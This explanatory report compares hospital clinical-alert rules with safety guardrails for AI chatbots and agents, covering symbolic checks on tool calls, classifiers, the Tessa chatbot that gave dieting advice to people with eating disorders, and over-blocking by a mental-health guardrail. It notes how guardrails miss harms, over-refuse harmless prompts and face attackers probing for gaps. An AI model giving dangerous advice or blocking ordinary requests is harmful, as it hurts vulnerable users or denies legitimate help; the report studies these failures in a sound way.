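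Fixed checks became more useful when language models began to act as agents, which call other software to look up records, cancel tickets or order drugs. Each tool call has a name and labelled values, so ordinary code can test it before it takes effect. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails. In one of their examples, software refuses to cancel an airline ticket unless the customer's ID matches the ticket owner's. Most of these guardrails are simple checks that test the values, reject a badly formed call, require the user to confirm, or display a fixed message. More elaborate ones control the order of steps or track where information goes.

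### What fixed checks could enforce

Before testing any checks, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for agent safety and security to see whether anyone had written rules that code could enforce. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety instructions, and another 19 set only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven contained rules clear enough to verify. In one benchmark, two nearly identical questions about a sales lead had opposite expected answers. People encoding clinical guidelines also met vague terms, such as "poor control", but they at least had a written guideline to interpret.

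The team then examined the rules for an airline booking agent, a voice assistant for cars and a medical records assistant. Language models wrote the medical rules. Fixed checks could enforce 42 of the 51 airline rules, 17 of the 18 car rules and 34 of the 57 medical rules, or 74% altogether. Of those 93 rules, 88 needed only simple checks.

The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. It could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that check would deny it to most of the people the airline meant to help.

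The team built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules, and the benchmark already included a check for one more. The team did not implement the other ten because they required medical knowledge it lacked, such as the right dose units for each drug. Hospitals spend years maintaining lists of such information.

Hong and colleagues ran each agent with and without the checks. All the agents had the full policy in their instructions:

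| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline booking | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero in every row. This result was guaranteed, because the team counted only violations of rules that the checks enforced, and the checks rejected any call that broke them. Like the 100% acceptance of hard stops in the Harvard practices, it doesn't show that the rules were right or complete.

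The effect on usefulness is more informative, because the checks could have made the agents worse. Task completion instead rose clearly for the car assistant and for the medical agent with the same tools. The gains on the airline test could be due to chance, because it had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that a blocked agent receives an error message giving the reason, and often then finds an acceptable way to finish the task.

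The guarantee is also limited because the checks for 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools needed an extra fact, such as the customer's ID, that the language model itself supplied. The code compares two IDs correctly every time, but another check has to establish that the ID belongs to the person in the conversation. The rules in Lyu and colleagues' mental-health guardrail similarly depend on a model's reading.

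### When any concept can trigger a block

Another kind of hybrid applies written logic to a model's internal activity. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity into thousands of separate features, on a small version of Meta's Llama model. They kept 134 features that seemed to respond to meaningful content in harmful prompts, such as crime and evading the police. They treated these features as concepts, wrote rules based on them, and tested each rule on 250 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones.

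The strictest rule flagged a prompt if any of the 134 concepts fired, meaning that the concept's activity passed a threshold on at least one word. It caught 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 91.2% of the safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. A rule that required all 134 concepts to fire flagged nothing.

A little arithmetic shows why the first rule failed. If each concept misfires on a share q of safe prompts, independently of the others, the share of safe prompts that trigger at least one is:

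1 − (1 − q)^134

This reaches 91.2% when q is only about 1.8%, so each concept could be right about 98% of safe prompts and the rule would still flag over 90% of them. The concepts surely overlap in practice, so their individual error rates were probably higher, but any safeguard that joins many conditions with "or" has this problem, including drug interaction software.

The best rule flagged a prompt when at least eight concepts fired on the same word. It caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged 21.6% of the safe ones. Llama Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful prompts, caught 39.2% and flagged no safe prompts. Aswal and Hudelot prefer their own rule because the difference between its two rates is larger. This difference is Youden's J, the formula used for the potassium cut-offs, and it suits a test in which half the prompts are harmful. If one prompt in 1,000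 were harmful, only about one in 275 of the rule's flags would be correct.

The study is a proof of concept with one small model and a small test set, and better features might perform much better. The rule's logic was completely transparent, but each of the 134 concepts responded strongly to several categories of harm, so nobody could say exactly what had made the rule fire.

### Fixed rules or learned judges

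Hong and colleagues argue for fixed rules because such rules can rule out an action, even when someone is trying to cause it. That certainty matters when an agent acts for a company, because one leaked patient database or one irreversible payment can be a disaster. Better models reduce violations but don't rule them out. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of airline tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. Hong and colleagues also object to learned checks because running a second model adds cost and still leaves some risk.

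Sharma and colleagues defend learned classifiers because they are flexible. Developers can describe a new danger in plain language, generate examples and retrain, without anticipating every wording. The classifier learns where the boundary lies from a list of both harmful and harmless content, and anyone with access to the constitution can read what the developers intended. But only tests can show whether the classifier learned what they intended, just as only tests revealed what the first Epic model had learned from billing codes.

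Hong and colleagues accept that learned checks are needed for tone, invented facts and common sense, which narrows the dispute. Code can test the labelled fields of a tool call, but it can't easily test the meaning of a paragraph, which is where the danger lies. Their complaint is strongest where developers rely on a model's judgement for something a line of code could settle, such as whether an airline agent may cancel a flight that has already taken off. LLMSymGuard illustrates the opposite risk of applying exact logic to unreliable facts.

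### Guardrails at the six stages

The six stages of the potassium rule also describe a guardrail:

| Stage | Hospital rule | Conversation classifier | Check on an agent's tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | The patient's condition and drugs | What the user intends and what the reply would make possible | What the customer wants and is entitled to |
| Recorded data | Codes, values and times | The conversation, files and search results | The tool call and the company's database |
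| Facts | Look-ups in lists of codes | A learned score | Labelled values, some from the language model |
| Evaluation | Comparison with fixed limits | Comparison with a threshold | Comparison with fixed limits |
| Action | Usually a warning | A block or a switch to a weaker model | A rejected call and an error message |
| Response | A clinician decides | The user edits the request, accepts the weaker answer or gives up | The agent tries something else |

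Evaluation is the easiest stage in all three columns. The first difference from hospitals is that guardrails read free text instead of codes, which mainly affects how the software obtains its facts. An analyst can find a missing drug code by reading the list, but reading a classifier's constitution won't reveal which phrasings the classifier misjudges. Hospitals have had a milder version of this problem when doctors added free-text instructions to a coded dose. The difference mostly disappears for tool calls, which are more like coded medical orders than conversation.

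A bigger difference from hospital alerts is that some users try to defeat guardrails. Doctors get around alerts to treat patients and gain nothing from finding a hole in a rule, whereas attackers search for holes. A fault that affects one case in a million would hurt almost nobody in a hospital, but an attacker who finds one in a guardrail can use it repeatedly and tell others. Average error rates therefore describe hospital alerts reasonably well but are a poor guide to protection against attack. Hong and colleagues found violations in 62% of the medical tasks they designed to provoke violations, compared with 23% of ordinary ones, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

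Hostile users also make a safeguard harder to examine. Wright and colleagues could publish the exact fault in the amiodarone reminder so other hospitals could look for it, but Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for security reasons. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply appears, so an honest user may pay for a false alarm. For an ordinary user with a harmless question, though, the hospital evidence on false alerts is still a fair guide.

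The third difference, that guardrails block automatically instead of advising an expert, is partly a matter of degree. Hospitals have used hard stops too, and the one in Philadelphia delayed treatment. But guardrails have no clinician to overrule a false alarm on the spot, and they lack the override comments that helped hospitals find broken rules. Claude users can report a mistaken block, but the company has to consider that the person complaining may have been attempting misuse. When a guardrail misses a danger, nothing signals the failure, just as nothing signals that a clinical reminder has failed to appear.

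Rerouting reduces the harm from a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's verification programmes work rather like the Japanese hospital's daily password, since someone outside the conversation decides who may go further. Anthropic, however, makes that decision in advance and for a whole organisation. The difference between guardrails and clinical alerts is smaller still for agents, because an agent that receives an error message can change its plan, much as a doctor can after reading a good alert.

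The laboratories' clearest advantage is central control. Anthropic had a new cybersecurity classifier ready 18 days after the export controls and a narrower biology classifier about two months after Fable 5's launch. By contrast, the amiodarone fault lasted for years, and many hospitals were slow to replace the first Epic sepsis model. But central updates spread mistakes just as quickly. Coders everywhere got the extra false alarms from June's classifier along with the model.

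Even Anthropic's safeguards are not fully centralized. The new biology classifier reached the company's own products before it reached the cloud services that resell the model, and developers who build on Claude directly have to set up rerouting themselves. Checks on tool calls are usually local. Each company that deploys a booking agent has to write checks for its own database and fare rules, just as hospitals had to fill in the curly braces of Arden Syntax. Somebody at the company also has to remember to update the checks when a field or a fare changes.

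## Clinical rules tested around medical chatbots, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, took its chatbot Tessa offline because it had given dieting advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Tessa began with written scripts, and its supplier later added software that composed new answers. Tessa's designers, NEDA and the supplier disagree on some points, but their accounts show that both the scripts and the generated text caused problems.

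### Tessa before and after the upgrade

Researchers at several universities wrote the chatbot Tessa to deliver an eight-session prevention programme to women at risk of an eating disorder. They scripted its replies because they did not think AI was ready for these users. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's later review of 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that Tessa's reply did not fit when a user gave an unexpected answer. Tessa once asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the script congratulated the user on the hard work. The praise suited the answers the writers had expected, so this was a specification gap. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which no longer rewarded the user's plan but did not address it either.

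Even this version was not purely scripted, because the supplier, X2AI (later Cass), provided an algorithm that sorted answers into positive, negative and unsure, and a crisis module that reacted to keywords. The algorithm once classified "No, sorry" as a yes. When a user wrote of "hurting myself with these conversations", the crisis module asked about suicidal thoughts, and the exchange kept repeating itself until the user left. In both cases, the software misread the user's input. The team kept the crisis module on in case it caught a real emergency.

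Chan and colleagues therefore called Tessa a hybrid. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the chatbot was never truly rule-based, citing its cheerful reply to a user who had written about self-hatred. But a simple script that praises every answer would produce the same reply.

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the contract allowed this. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had consulted NEDA and that it believed the original closed system was still running.

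Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon suggested targets for weekly weight loss and daily calories. NEDA disabled it less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the generated answers drew on authoritative sources and came with disclaimers, and that Tessa had recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Those precautions guard against false information, but Tessa had given ordinary dieting advice that was dangerous for people with eating disorders.

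The upgrade does not explain every complaint. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder organisation reported that Tessa had urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, denied that her team had written it. The published accounts don't establish who wrote it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, NEDA found an underlying issue with Tessa but did not say what it was.

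Thompson said in VentureBeat's *eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* that Tessa went wrong in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, during a surge of traffic that she blamed partly on people trying to trick the chatbot. The rate is low, but a chatbot for people with eating disorders can do serious harm with a single reply.

Tessa's main safeguard had been its closed list of replies, but the generated answers did not come from that list. NEDA had a policy against such advice, but nobody seems to have turned it into a check on the new feature. As with the amiodarone reminder, the people who changed the software were not responsible for its medical content. Chan and colleagues had recommended regular transcript reviews even for a finished chatbot, because any change could introduce new faults. Their own reviews had taken no more than 60 hours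 over six months.

Developers of eating disorder chatbots still mostly use scripts, and *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* names Tessa as one likely reason.

### Four rules from two trainees

Lyu and colleagues built a mental-health guardrail meant to check each reply before the user sees it. Tessa lacked a similar check. The team drafted the rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them while labelling 94 user messages.

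| When the rule applies | What it requires of the reply | What happens if the reply breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The user is in crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm | It contains 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers | A fallback message replaces the reply |
| The user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, or the user is in crisis | It suggests a licensed medical or mental-health professional | The software adds a referral line |
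| Always | It gives no dose or instructions for a medication it names | A fallback message replaces the reply |
| The conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating | It gives no numeric target and does not affirm the behaviour | A fallback message replaces the reply |

A user counts as being in crisis if their message contains thoughts or plans of harm, signs of an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantities. Otherwise, severity is the higher of the user's distress and impairment grades.

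When the two trainees labelled the 94 messages, they disagreed on whether the first rule applied to 14 of them, partly because nobody had decided whether "self-harm" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One trainee ruled in writing that the term included such self-injury but not disordered eating. That trainee's written answers settled all four open questions about the rules, so on those points the rules, though explicit, reflect one person's judgement. The trainees' labels differed in some way on 52 messages, and the more experienced trainee's label prevailed.

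The team then used a solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, to confirm seven properties of the rules. One is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the first rule unless the user is in crisis. The solver can recheck the rules within seconds of a change, which would be useful to hospitals with thousands of interacting rules.

When the language model that extracts the facts can't determine one, the guardrail fails closed. It treats an unknown crisis signal as present, unknown distress as high, and an unknown referral as absent. The programmers chose this default, and the trainees considered it only later.

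### Written rules against a language model judge

In a simpler design, called an LLM judge, a language model receives the written rules and the conversation and returns a verdict in one step. Lyu and colleagues compared the two designs on 294 conversations, using the same model (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and the same rule text for both. Their outcomes matched in only 104 conversations (35.4%).

| Measure | Guardrail with coded rules | LLM judge |
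|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms, by the trainees' labels | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed violations of the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocks among conversations sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Replies flagged for lacking a crisis number that they contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Outcomes that changed when the model's answers could vary at random | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
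| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The judge raised fewer false alarms. Both designs caught 11 of the 13 violations of the crisis rule in the labelled messages, but the coded guardrail raised 50 alarms, of which 22% were correct, while the judge raised 34, of which 32% were correct.

The judge did worst on the easiest fact to check, whether a reply contained a crisis number. It flagged 55 of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911 as lacking one. When the team asked the same model only whether each of those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54, so it could find the number but did not apply the rule correctly. When allowed to write out its reasons, it still flagged 54 of the 65.

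The coded guardrail can't make this mistake because it finds the number with an exact text search. The judge did not have the search result, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But even after the team cancelled every such error, agreement between the two designs rose to at most 41.5%.

The judge also applied the fourth rule badly. Lyu checked a random 20 of its 106 flags under that rule, and 19 of the flagged replies contained neither a numeric target nor any affirmation of the behaviour. The other flag was correct, and the coded guardrail had missed that reply because the model reported no numeric target. Both designs missed three other targets in the same group of conversations.

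The coded guardrail's errors were at least traceable. The team could identify the fact responsible for each of the 37 changes in its outcomes between runs, but had nothing to inspect for the judge's 30 changes. Nobody has tested whether tracing changes this way helps an outside auditor find and correct mistakes.

### A reworded question and 50 more blocks

After the trainees settled the open questions, the team added self-injury to the guardrail's first rule and narrowed the definition of acute distress. "I can't take it anymore" now counted as a crisis signal if it referred to the person's life, but not to a breakup. Evidence of impairment had to relate to the person's symptoms or state of mind. The programmers also reworded the questions the model answered when it extracted the facts.

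The revision seemed to improve the crisis signals on the trainees' labelled messages, raising their specificity from 27.6% to 60.5% while lowering their sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. The team then ran the old and new versions on 500 prompts from Health-ORSC-Bench, an over-refusal test built by other researchers. Its prompts sound risky, but at least four of seven guard models had classified each one as harmless. The guardrail blocked 30 of the replies (6.0%) before the revision and 80 (16.0%) after it.

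Because the rules and the extracted facts are separate, the team could combine old and new versions to find the cause:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the old questions | 30 blocked | Only one outcome changed |
| Facts from the new questions | 74 blocked | 80 blocked |

The new questions alone account for 44 of the 50 extra blocks. For 56 prompts, the model left acute distress undetermined and gave its answer in a format the software could not read. A repair program fixed the formatting without changing the answer. The fail-closed policy then treated the undetermined signal as present, which classified the user as in crisis. The guardrail blocked all 56 replies because none contained a crisis number. Before the revision, it had blocked only one of them.

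Among the other 444 prompts, the share blocked fell from 6.5% to 5.4%. The narrower definition therefore seems to have worked as the trainees intended wherever the model applied it. A hospital analyst who tested only the rules, or only the labelled messages, would have approved the change.

The guardrail's most common intervention was adding a referral line, not blocking the reply. It added one to 364 of the 500 replies, in 359 cases because the model had not determined the user's distress or impairment and the policy set the missing value to high. Only 56 replies passed unchanged, and these are not the 56 with malformed answers. The new questions did not specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined", and this gap in the model's instructions may explain many of the referrals. The team has not tested this explanation, and a single message may contain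 too little information for the model to decide.

Lyu and colleagues also calculated what other policies would have done with the same facts. If undetermined facts had triggered no rule, the guardrail would have passed 471 replies unchanged, added a referral line to 5 and blocked 24. If a person had reviewed every conversation with an undetermined fact, they would have read 431 of the 500.

In August 2026, the trainees saw that the cautious policy had added a referral line to nearly three-quarters of the replies to harmless prompts, and they kept it. Their choice is defensible if it prevents even a few missed crises, and an extra referral line is much less disruptive than a blocked reply. But the team has no evidence that the policy catches any crises the alternatives would miss, and prompts selected for being harmless can't provide it.

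### What the proof covered

The solver's proof and the exhaustive check guarantee that the rules are consistent, that the same facts always produce the same outcome, and that a fact recorded as true has exactly the effect the rules specify. These guarantees don't depend on the language model, and they held throughout the episode with the 56 malformed answers.

The proof does not cover whether the facts are true or the rules are sensible. The trainees decided that only 988 and 911 count as crisis numbers, so a reply that directs a British user to a British crisis line breaks the first rule. Two of the five chatbots in the 294 conversations never gave either number. A reply that quotes a calorie figure to warn that it is too low counts as giving a numeric target. The solver accepts the results for the British crisis line and the calorie warning because they follow from the rules as written.

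The fourth rule would forbid the advice that Tessa gave Maxwell, but the guardrail might still have missed it. The guardrail checks one message and one reply at a time, and Maxwell mentioned eating disorders at the start of the conversation. If a later message asked only for more detail, the model might confidently classify the context as neither self-harm nor disordered eating. The fail-closed policy helps only when the model classifies the context as unknown. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the guardrail is not ready for public use.

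### Other designs and who wrote their tests

Other teams in 2026 put clinical knowledge in different parts of the system. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the company Sword Health that reads the whole conversation. A small classifier based on MindGuard, an earlier set of guardrail models for mental-health chatbots, first flags messages that may indicate risk. A second model rechecks each flagged message to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms a risk, the software adds a written clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions. The protocol guides the reply but can't guarantee its content, because the chatbot still writes it.

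The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to judge medical replies. Its developers trained it on the outputs of a general guardrail model and six specialist models, which covered skills such as checking calculations and applying medical requirements. In one of the report's examples, a reply recommends a statin but cites a guideline that does not cover cholesterol as high as the patient's.

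Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, used medical knowledge only in training. For each question, their language model wrote eight answers. A scoring program checked the answers against a graph of about 847,000 medical concepts, and the team trained the model to prefer answers with higher scores. The score multiplies three parts:

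score = (normal body limits) × (plausible medical links) × (1 − severity of the worst drug interaction)

Each part lies between 0 and 1, so an interaction with a severity of 0.9 cuts the score by 90% however good the rest of the answer is. When the team averaged the three parts instead, the share of safe answers fell from 90.8% to 86.2%.

The fourth system, described in *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses the oldest techniques. It puts keyword rules around a language model that advises on wounds. The rules route each question, assign a risk level when they find words such as "pus" or "crepitus", and replace answers that contain banned phrases.

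| System | Test data | Who made the tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | 662 simulated conversations | The developers, starting from a public collection of posts; five psychologists labelled the conversations | Sensitivity 92%, specificity 85% |
| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | 11 sets of medical replies | The developers, partly from existing public tests | Mean F1 of 82.3% to 87.4%, depending on model size |
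| Abdullah and colleagues | 500 invented clinical scenarios | Experts writing for the project | 90.8% of answers safe, against 69.5% with a standard training method |
| Quadri and colleagues | Example workflows | The developers | No measured results |

MedGuard's F1 scores combine sensitivity and PPV into one number, so they do not show how often it flags a harmless reply. Its developers also defined "unsafe" to include any reply that can't be shown to be safe from the available information, so their benchmark rewards guardrails that fail closed by flagging such replies.

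Abdullah and colleagues' headline figure has a related problem, because the program that graded the final answers had also scored the model's answers during training. The team recognised this and added independent checks. A fixed rule checker passed 86.4% of the new model's answers, compared with 65.2% under the standard method. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the new model's answers and 14.1% of the standard one's. With only 100 answers per system, the true rate for the new model could be from about 2% to 11%. The improvement looks real, but it was measured on invented cases, not patients' records.

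Areias and colleagues have the strongest evidence on how a guardrail changes replies. Psychologists who did not know whether the guardrail was on rated how the chatbots handled risk. With the guardrail on, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat. On two tests from other researchers, the design had a sensitivity of 88% on both and specificities of 98% and 94%, though those tests used single messages.

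Three-quarters of the 662 conversations involved risk, far more than would be normal for a public chatbot. If one conversation in 100 did, a guardrail with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 6%. The psychologists rated the handling of risk only in conversations where they had found it, so the study can't show how a needless protocol affects users in the other conversations. Starting a protocol or rerouting a conversation by mistake should still do less damage than blocking it by mistake.

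*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes another mild response in Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a suicide risk. Like the red bar in Zurich, the banner adds information without stopping anything.

### Misread, missing and outdated facts

Abdullah and colleagues deliberately added extraction errors to measure their effect. When the software matched 10% of medical terms to the wrong concept, the share of safe answers fell from 90.8% to 87.1%. When it ignored the negation in 10% of cases, so that "denies metformin use" counted as taking metformin, the share fell to 86.4%. Ignoring a negation does more damage because it turns a fact about the patient into its opposite. In this design, extraction happens during training, so its mistakes become part of the model and would not show up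 in later logs.

Medi-Gemma's keyword rules seem open to the same error. Quadri and colleagues describe no step for negation, so a note that says "no odor" would presumably put the wound in the high-risk group. That mistake is at least cautious, but the way the system handles missing numbers can make patients look healthier than they are. It converts entries such as "unknown" to blanks, then fills the blanks with 0.0 so that its dashboard can display them. Quadri and colleagues call these defaults safe in the sense that the software doesn't crash. An unmeasured wound would therefore appear to have an area of zero, as if it had healed, and a patient who wasn't asked about pain would appear to have none. The saline alert made the same mistake with missing vital signs until its developers added rules to prevent it.

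Outdated knowledge is a particular problem when developers build it in through training. Abdullah and colleagues' graph is a fixed snapshot, and gaps in it were the largest source of remaining errors, two-thirds of them in cancer care, where treatments change fast. The scoring program can't penalise an interaction that is missing from the graph, so it may give a dangerous new combination a reassuring score. To add a new drug, developers have to update the graph, retrain the scoring program and then retrain the language model, which took about 43 hours of computing on specialised chips the first time.

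## Testing and outside checks after release, 2018 to 2026

Faults like the one in the amiodarone reminder can begin long after release, so hospitals have developed several ways to check rules already in use.

### Test patients, code lists and silent runs

*Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) describes a Delphi study, in which experts rate a list separately, see the group's answers and then rate it again. Twenty-eight experts cut an initial list of 72 practices to 47, and 25 of those experts then rated each remaining practice for importance and feasibility. The practices fall into seven categories: knowledge management, design, building, testing, deployment, monitoring, and people and governance.

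The panel considered the full list an ideal that many hospitals lack the staff to reach. The most robust practices also require a data warehouse, a separate database for analysis. Some faults are partly the record system vendor's responsibility, so a hospital can't prevent them alone. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether hospitals that follow the practices have fewer malfunctions.

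One basic precaution is regression testing, which means repeating old tests after every change to confirm that whatever used to work still does. For a reminder, staff keep a set of invented patients, some of whom should trigger it, and rerun them after each upgrade or code change. An invented patient from 2008 would have had amiodarone under its old code and would have kept passing the test. Staff would have exposed the fault only by ordering amiodarone afresh for an invented patient, from the same menu that doctors used. The work also never ends. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes an American case report that calls regression testing before upgrades "a daunting task", because so many outside systems change and the departments that run them seldom coordinate.

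Hospitals can also keep a list of which rules depend on which codes and value sets. Before changing a drug's code, an analyst can then look up the rules that use it. This prevents the fault instead of detecting it later, but only if the list is complete and the analyst consults it.

A new rule can also run silently on real patients before doctors see its alerts. Partners HealthCare did this for at least two weeks with each of 248 new or revised alerts between 2015 and 2017. All had passed formal testing, but 92 (37%) turned out to have a malfunction or significant room for improvement. Another check just after activation found problems in 45 (18%), almost always caused by the move into the live system.

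Staff can review patients' charts during the silent run to check whether the alerts are correct. If 60 randomly chosen alerts are all correct, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rule's alerts are false, because if 5% were false, a sample of 60 would contain no false alerts only 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60).

### How a firing-rate alarm works

A rule's firing rate is the number of times it triggers in a day, week or month. A firing-rate alarm compares the latest count with the rule's history. Suppose a reminder appears 100 times in an average week. Counts of independent events have a standard deviation of about the square root of their average, here 10. Almost all normal weeks will therefore have between 70 and 130 reminders, which is within three standard deviations of the average. The alarm goes off when a count is outside that range.

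Now suppose a code change breaks the reminder in one of two ways. It might silence 60% of the reminders at once, or it might affect only new patients, who replace a quarter of the old ones each year:

| Weeks after the change | Expected count, sudden fall | Expected count, gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 99 |
| 13 | 40 | 93 |
| 26 | 40 | 87 |
| 52 | 40 | 75 |
| 65 | 40 | 70 |

The sudden fall triggers the alarm in the first week. The gradual fall takes 65 weeks to bring the expected count down to the limit, but an unusually low week would probably trigger the alarm after about eight months. A second test, which goes off when the count stays below 100 for eight weeks in a row, would typically detect the gradual fall after about six months.

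Each extra test also adds false alarms. If a hospital monitored 200 reminders that all worked properly, chance alone would trigger the first test nearly 30 times a year and the second about 40 times.

An alarm that uses the previous few weeks as its baseline can adjust to new clinics and changing seasons. But if this alarm used the average of the previous 12 weeks, the gradual fall would put each new count only about 4% below the baseline, well within normal variation. The baseline would fall along with the count, so the alarm might never go off.

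### What the alarms found

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. One researcher looked through the graphs and marked 21 alerts as suspicious. On investigation, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. The other four were malfunctions that neither staff nor users had noticed:

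| Alert | What went wrong | Effect on the count | Did the statistical alarm detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the approved set of orders for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A routine update of the pharmacy list replaced the placeholder entry that triggered the rule | Fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 | Yes |
| Give the flu vaccine before discharge | Staff switched the rule off after flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on | No seasonal rise in two winters | No |
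| Record the height of patients with blood cancers | The rule referred to a department that was no longer active in the record system | Fell to zero | Yes |
| Prescribe an antiplatelet drug for coronary artery disease | Someone changed the list of drugs that suppress the alert | At least doubled, for unknown reasons | Yes |

The enoxaparin alert still appeared occasionally because some doctors had saved the placeholder among their favourites, so an alarm that went off only when the count reached zero would have missed the fault. The statistical method did not work for the flu alert because the method needs a stable history, and this alert normally does not fire for much of the year.

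The statistical tests were suitable for 154 of the alerts and flagged 62. Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a PPV of 29%, but these figures measure agreement with the researcher who read the graphs, not with confirmed faults. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts had confirmed malfunctions, though nobody investigated most of the others. That would be a poor record for a warning that interrupts doctors, but the tests flagged about one alert a month, and a false alarm takes only some of an analyst's time.

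Partners HealthCare had a similar yield when it used an automatic alarm to monitor its live alerts. Analysts reviewed 97 changes in firing patterns over 11 months, and five led them to correct a rule. Most of the others were real changes that needed no action.

Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical models on four reminders with known faults at Brigham and Women's. No single model detected every fault. Five models detected the faults in the lead-testing reminder, which had stopped abruptly, and in a reminder about pneumococcal vaccination. In the reported results, only the sixth model detected the fault in the amiodarone reminder, which had faded gradually, and none detected the fault in a reminder about aspirin.

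These studies looked back over years of data, but a live alarm has to work with the few days since a fault began. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht present an alarm designed for daily use. It removes the weekly cycle from the counts and takes the last 14 days. For each day when a change could have happened, it calculates how much better separate averages for the days before and after fit the counts than a single average. A large improvement suggests that something has changed.

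The method detected 22 known changes faster than older methods. Liu and colleagues then created artificial changes in real data. Their alarm worked well when the count doubled or halved, but was only slightly better than random scores when the count changed by about a fifth. If a quarter of patients turn over each year, the count falls by about 1% in 14 days, so an alarm of this kind would almost certainly have missed the amiodarone fault.

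For a learned model, a normal firing rate is even weaker evidence that it is working properly, because the model can rank patients less accurately while triggering just as many alerts. *State of the AI* describes a programme that checks radiology models daily for technical failures and weekly for changes in their use and in the data they receive. To find out whether a model is still accurate, a hospital also has to compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model.

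Another approach is to count the events that a safeguard should prevent. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* describes a large Korean hospital that installed software to prevent excessive doses of high-risk drugs. After the software went live, researchers found nine orders above the maximum dose. They re-examined the program and corrected an error, after which no more such orders appeared. Counting works well when the record clearly shows each failure, as it does for a dose limit, but is much harder for a missed blood test whose consequences may take years to appear.

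### Mayo Clinic's alert review

Mayo Clinic began with the alerts that staff dismissed most. Al Wahsh and colleagues used reporting tools built into the record system to screen alerts from January to June 2023. The system logged about 51 million alert events, of which 3.7 million interrupted a user. The team focused on interruptive alerts in hospital care that users overrode, and left out drug interaction and allergy alerts.

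They sorted the data in two ways. In the first, they ranked alerts by number of overrides and looked for any whose daily count had at least doubled or halved. In the second, they broke the overrides down by hospital, profession and department before ranking the alerts. Both showed the same trends, but the second also showed where the problems were concentrated.

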